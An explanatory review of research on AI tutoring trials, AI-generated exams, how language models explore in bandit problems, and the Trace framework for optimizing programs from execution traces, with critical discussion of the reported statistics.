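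Other students may distrust AI or not want it in a course they chose for its human teachers. An international survey from the same year found that people in emerging markets trusted AI more, which would fit the rise in poorer countries if that rise is real. Students may also be discouraged when they struggle with code and then see AI write it easily.

A more positive possibility is that some students found ChatGPT more useful than the course and left to learn from it directly. In a survey after the course, only about 2% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT elsewhere, but students who had left were probably the least likely to answer. Students who used the course's own chat mostly asked about programming concepts, and only 1–4% of conversations were attempts to get homework answers.

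### Later trials of AI tutoring

Newer trials suggest that results depend heavily on how the tool works. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys such experiments, including one with 839 Turkish high school students. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 solved more problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 0.19 standard deviations below students who had practised without AI. Students whose GPT-4 was instructed to act as a tutor did about as well as those without AI. The estimated gain of 0.40 standard deviations for users in Code in Place looks high by comparison, though people who choose to use a tool may benefit more from it than a whole class would.

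*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial in which instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Among 7,200 students, the tools improved results on supervised, in-person exams and did not change engagement. A drop in engagement like the one in Code in Place is therefore not inevitable. Nie and colleagues had warned that students in a free course can leave more easily than those who need a grade.

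Two other trials looked at what makes an AI tutor effective. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, researchers in Toronto and Pennsylvania found that Numi, an AI tutor for maths practice, helped students. They think this was because it took students through their mistakes step by step, while students without it could just skim a worked solution. The Hechinger Report describes an AI tutor for a Python course in which a second algorithm tracks how students answer questions and edit their code, then adjusts the difficulty of the practice problems. Early results were encouraging. This design resembles that of the maths tutor, except that it uses a language model to converse with students.

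AI tutors can also match human tutors, at least for some purposes. *StudentBench* (2026) compared the two on preparing students for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and found equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was within a quarter of a standard deviation. The AI tutors used only two prompts, one to plan the lesson and one to teach it.

### Exams written by AI

Teachers also need good exams, which can take hours or days to write. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, including Nie and Brunskill, had OpenAI's o3-mini write multiple-choice questions from each course's own materials. The model also judged every question, and the judged questions went back into the prompt as good and bad examples. Once the model had 20 acceptable questions, it checked them again and kept the ten hardest.

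The team tried the exams in 71 college classes. Another 20 classes, all in statistics, got questions that experts had written for an Advanced Placement practice exam, part of a programme that offers college-level courses in US high schools. In total, 1,686 students took part. Isley and colleagues analysed the answers with a standard model of test questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

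The parameter *a* measures how sharply a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. It averaged 1.3 for the AI's questions and 1.2 for the experts', a difference small enough to be chance. The AI's questions were easier, and students answered 60% of them correctly, compared with 39% of the experts'. Classes were not randomly assigned to exams, and the experts' questions covered only statistics, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial would be. The experts also had not written their questions for these courses. A language model picked them to fit each class, starting with the hardest questions, which may explain part of the difference in difficulty.

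## Can language models explore and learn from feedback?

The maths tutor had to send each kind of reply to some children before anyone could tell which kind helped. Any system that learns from its own choices must likewise try options before it can tell which work. During his 2024 internship at Google DeepMind, Nie studied how well language models do this when they can learn only from the history in their prompt.

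### Bandits and the film task

The standard test is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In each round, a player picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The player doesn't know the arms' average rewards and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Researchers measure its losses as regret:

regret = sum over all rounds of (average reward of the best arm − average reward of the chosen arm)

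A player that settles on the second-best arm adds the same amount of regret every round. A good player makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so its regret per round falls towards zero.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a classical algorithm that achieves this. In each round it picks the arm with the highest score:

score = mean reward so far + α√(log t / N)

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, *N* is the number of times the player has picked that arm, and α sets how much the rule explores. The second term is a bonus for arms with little data. Suppose α is 1 and *t* is 100. An arm with a mean of 0.6 after 95 picks scores about 0.82, and an arm with a mean of 0.5 after 5 picks scores about 1.46, so the rule picks the second arm despite its lower mean. Its bonus shrinks with each pick, and if its mean stays at 0.5, the rule goes back to the first arm after about 40 more rounds.

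In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) wrote such problems out as text for language models. Their test suite, BanditBench, has 16 versions of the plain problem, with 5 or 20 arms, and a film recommendation task based on ratings from the MovieLens website. In the film task, the best choice depends on the user, so the prompt gives the user's age, job and location, and five numbers that summarize their taste. The model recommends one of 10 or 30 films in each of 200 rounds.

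The team tried two main remedies for poor exploration. First, they had ordinary software compute both terms of the UCB score for every arm and put them in the prompt, so the model only had to add the two terms for each arm and pick the arm with the largest sum. Second, they fine-tuned the model. They ran UCB on practice problems, recorded its choices, and trained the model to predict each choice from the history before it. For the film task they used LinUCB, a version of UCB that estimates rewards from numbers describing the user.

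To compare methods, Nie and colleagues ran each one 30 times and tested every pair for a difference in total reward. A method wins a comparison if its reward is significantly higher, and its win rate is the percentage of comparisons it wins. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the film task:

| Method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw history | 0% |
| Raw history, after fine-tuning | 28.6% |
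| Computed values | 46.4% |
| Computed values and five example runs by LinUCB | 60.7% |
| Computed values, after fine-tuning | 89.3% |
| LinUCB itself | 96.4% |

A win rate of 0% means Flash never significantly beat another method, not that all its recommendations were bad. The percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the gap between the best version of Flash and LinUCB is only two comparisons. That gap doesn't measure how much reward Flash gave up.

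The 89.3% is also weak evidence that Flash learned to explore, since the software had already estimated how uncertain each reward is, which is the hard part. The plain bandits are a better test. There, Flash was fine-tuned on raw histories and had to work out the averages itself. Its win rate rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, above the best result for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (60.0%) but well below UCB (90.6%). Some of the skill carried over to harder problems. After training on easy problems with 5 arms, Flash won 48.4% of comparisons on hard ones with 20, compared with 34.0% for an untrained Flash that was given a summary of the history.

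Without fine-tuning, Flash hardly improved with experience. On bandits with yes-or-no rewards, UCB had picked the best arm 32.7% of the time after 100 rounds and 65.0% after 1,000. Flash with the computed values went from 14.4% to 16.8%.

### Do newer models explore better?

Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, but some of its successors and competitors have similar problems. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Over 50 rounds, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one helper almost immediately and keep using it, and in many runs it was the worse one. UCB usually ended up favouring the better helper. Some wrong choices were unavoidable because 50 rounds are too few to identify the better helper reliably. But a model that stops trying the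 other helper can't discover its mistake.

In larger experiments with several agents, Choi and colleagues found that telling the models to balance exploration against using what they knew often worked worse than picking at random. Their remedy goes further than EVOLvE's because an algorithm related to LinUCB makes the choice itself.

More time to reason helps, but mostly with a skill other than exploration. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the 90% button. This separates choosing what to test from drawing a conclusion, two skills that a normal bandit problem mixes together.

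The 46 people who finished the study were right about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Perfect play would have been right 67.8% of the time. Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut their losses from bad button choices by only 3.0 points. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose buttons worse, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

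A model's background knowledge can also stop it from exploring. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini recommended shirts to someone in a cold climate. The researchers had made the tank top the best option, worth 75 points. Gemini had earned 50 from a T-shirt and 25 from a flannel shirt, but never tried the tank top because it was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. That guess would be sensible and save time in ordinary life, but it becomes a problem when the rewards contradict it and the model still doesn't test it.

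Two papers also provide some evidence on models from 2026. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, allocate their measurements badly when the results are noisy. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error, so they might do better with more time to reason or a hint about the noise. *ExplorationBench* (2026), which has more encouraging results, puts AI systems in artificial worlds whose rules contradict familiar knowledge, so they can't succeed by recalling facts. The strongest of the ten systems learned the rules and applied them to new problems, although results varied a lot between runs and further exploration sometimes undid earlier progress.

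Training can improve exploration or make it worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models that learned from UCB's choices, or by reinforcement learning, performed about as well as UCB, which supports the fine-tuning remedy from EVOLvE. The reinforcement-learning versions transferred better to new kinds of bandit. But in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, explored less of its surroundings after reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks. Its score on the study's coverage measure fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. The two results are compatible, since a bandit task itself rewards exploration, while a model that trains on familiar tasks may get more reward by going straight for the goal.

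### Trace: learning from how a program ran

In a bandit problem the feedback is a single number, but when a program fails, the feedback can include much more, such as an error message, a user's complaint, or the values the program computed along the way. Trace, the library from Nie's internship at Microsoft Research, uses this information for generative optimization, in which a language model repeatedly revises a program or prompt based on feedback. AccelOpt does the same for chip code.

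Trace borrows an idea from the training of neural networks. When a network makes a prediction, software records every calculation between the network's weights and the final error. It then works backwards through the record to compute a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This lets engineers adjust billions of weights at once without testing them one by one. A program made of prompts and ordinary code usually has no gradient, because derivatives aren't defined for text.

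In *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) proposed that an execution trace can serve the same purpose as a gradient. The trace records the steps a program took and the values it computed, so it shows how each editable part contributed to the result. The Trace framework selects the steps that connect the editable parts to the output and passes them, with the feedback, to an optimizer called OptoPrime. A gradient is itself a direction for improvement, but a trace only contains the information for working one out, so OptoPrime uses a language model (GPT-4 in most of the experiments) to do that.

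One of the paper's examples is small enough to follow by hand. The program has one editable number, *x*, which starts at −1, and a fixed number *b*, which is 1. It runs three steps:

- a = bar(x), which gives 2
- y = b + a, which gives 3
- z = a × y, which gives 6

The feedback is "Output should be larger." OptoPrime gives the language model these steps and values, the feedback, and a short description of each function. It describes "bar" only as doing negative scaling. Working backwards, the model can infer that *z* grows when *a* grows, and that *a* grows when *x* falls, so it should lower *x*.

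Suppose the model proposes −2. If "bar" multiplies by −2, as the values suggest, then *a* becomes 4, *y* becomes 5 and *z* rises to 20. The gradient of *z* at the starting point is −10, which also shows that lowering *x* increases *z*. Trace then runs the program with the new number and records the next trace. Without a trace, the model would have only the input −1, the output 6 and the feedback that 6 was too small, which isn't enough to determine whether to raise or lower *x*.

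Cheng and colleagues tested this on 30 randomly generated numerical problems. OptoPrime did about as well as Adam, a standard method that uses gradients, but did poorly when the team hid the trace. Without the trace, OptoPrime was also much worse at writing code to control a simulated robot arm.

They also used Trace to improve a program that answers questions from Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult language and reasoning tasks. The program came from DSPy, a library with its own prompt optimizer. With step-by-step reasoning, the original program got 70.4% right, DSPy's optimizer raised this to 71.6%, and OptoPrime raised it to 78.6%. Most of the benefit was on algorithmic tasks, where OptoPrime reached 80.6%, compared with 70.0% for DSPy's optimizer.

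In this comparison, DSPy's optimizer could change only the prompt, while OptoPrime could also rewrite the code that extracts the answer from the model's reply. Since a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error, better extraction may explain part of OptoPrime's gain. On most tasks, OptoPrime was about as accurate as TextGrad, a similar library in which written criticism passes backwards through the program. The experiments took 1.6 to 2.6 times as long with TextGrad, which calls the language model many times for each update.

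Feedback can also be noisy, because the same program may pass a task once and fail it the next. POLCA, which Ren and colleagues built on Trace, keeps retesting promising candidates and averaging their scores, and it rejects new candidates that are nearly identical to old ones. It raised the success rate from 39.2% to 42.5% on 105 customer-service tasks that it hadn't trained on, though a rival method, OpenEvolve, reached 42.2%.

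### How much should the optimizer see?

Few developers use these methods. In a survey of AI agents, only 9% of the systems used any automated design, even for adjusting prompts. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) suspect that the difficulty lies in the setup. The study varies three setup choices an engineer has to make: the starting program, how much of each trace to show the optimizer, and how many trials to show it at once.

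The team studied the choice of starting program using two tasks from Kaggle, which hosts data science competitions. The optimizer had to improve a program that makes predictions from data, written either as one function or as several. On Spaceship Titanic, where the program predicts which passengers of a fictional ship disappeared, the best version with several functions beat 86.6% of leaderboard entries, compared with 72.7% for the best version with one function. On house prices, the best one-function version did better, beating 75.6% of entries compared with 54.6% for the best version with several functions.

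The reversal is smaller than it looks. On Spaceship Titanic, the best programs were 80.43% and 80.00% accurate, and the averages over five runs were almost identical (79.69% and 79.65%). Many scores on that leaderboard are so close that a tiny improvement moves a program up many places. On house prices, the single function was better on average as well.

Nie and colleagues varied the length of the trace by having the optimizer write Python code to play eight Atari games and revise it after either a single move or 25 to 400 moves. Longer traces worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single moves worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Longer traces may have helped in Space Invaders because a shot scores points only later. But an even split is also the most likely result if trace length made no difference, so the case for choosing the length game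 by game depends on how large and consistent the differences in score are within each game.

The best number of trials also varied. Across eight hard language tasks, showing the optimizer one example at a time gave the best final accuracy on three tasks, showing it three examples was best on another three tasks, and showing it five was best on the other two.

The team then varied all three choices together. The optimizer, Claude Sonnet 5, rewrote a harness, the program that manages a model's prompts and turns its replies into commands. The harness ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks in a computer terminal. Of 18 combinations, the one that scored highest on TBLite, the benchmark used for training, solved 80.0% of TBLite's test tasks but only 26.7% on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. A different combination scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 40.0%.

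Each score comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so a single task changes a score by 0.067. The combination that scored 40.0% solved six tasks, and four others solved five. Nie and colleagues conclude that the starting program matters most, because changing it moved the TBLite score by up to 0.467 (seven tasks), compared with 0.400 (six tasks) for the length of the trace and 0.333 (five tasks) for the number of trials. These differences are too close to support a ranking.

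The study also questions an assumption in Nie's earlier Trace paper, that the optimizer's context (everything the language model reads before it proposes a change) is sufficient for it to improve the program. In a task with many steps, it is often unclear what context would be sufficient, and more information can make the result worse. With the other choices kept as in the best TBLite combination, showing the whole trace instead of half of it cut the score from 12 of the 15 tasks to 6, a large drop even with so few tasks.

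Since the context has a limited size, longer traces leave room for fewer tasks. Nie and colleagues propose a rule for dividing the space:

number of steps to show per task = ⅔ × (length of a task's instructions / length of one recorded step)

The engineer then adds as many tasks as will fit. The team set the fraction using TBLite, where it gives about 8 steps. They then applied it to DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, where it gives about 51. They tried five context sizes, with three combinations of steps and tasks for each. The rule's choice was always within 0.008 of the best score, and on average within 0.003. Always choosing the longest traces fell short of the best score by 0.029 on average.

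In the reverse direction, from DeepSWE to TBLite, the average shortfall was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for always choosing the longest traces and 0.082 for always choosing the most tasks. Nearly all of the rule's shortfall came from one context size, where its choice scored 0.441 and a combination with 31 steps scored 0.626. DeepSWE gives almost the same fraction as TBLite, so the two directions test one rule on two benchmarks. On TBLite, that rule failed badly once in five tries. The close results on DeepSWE are also less impressive than they seem, because the three combinations often had similar scores there. With 53 test tasks, a difference of 0.008 is less than half a task.
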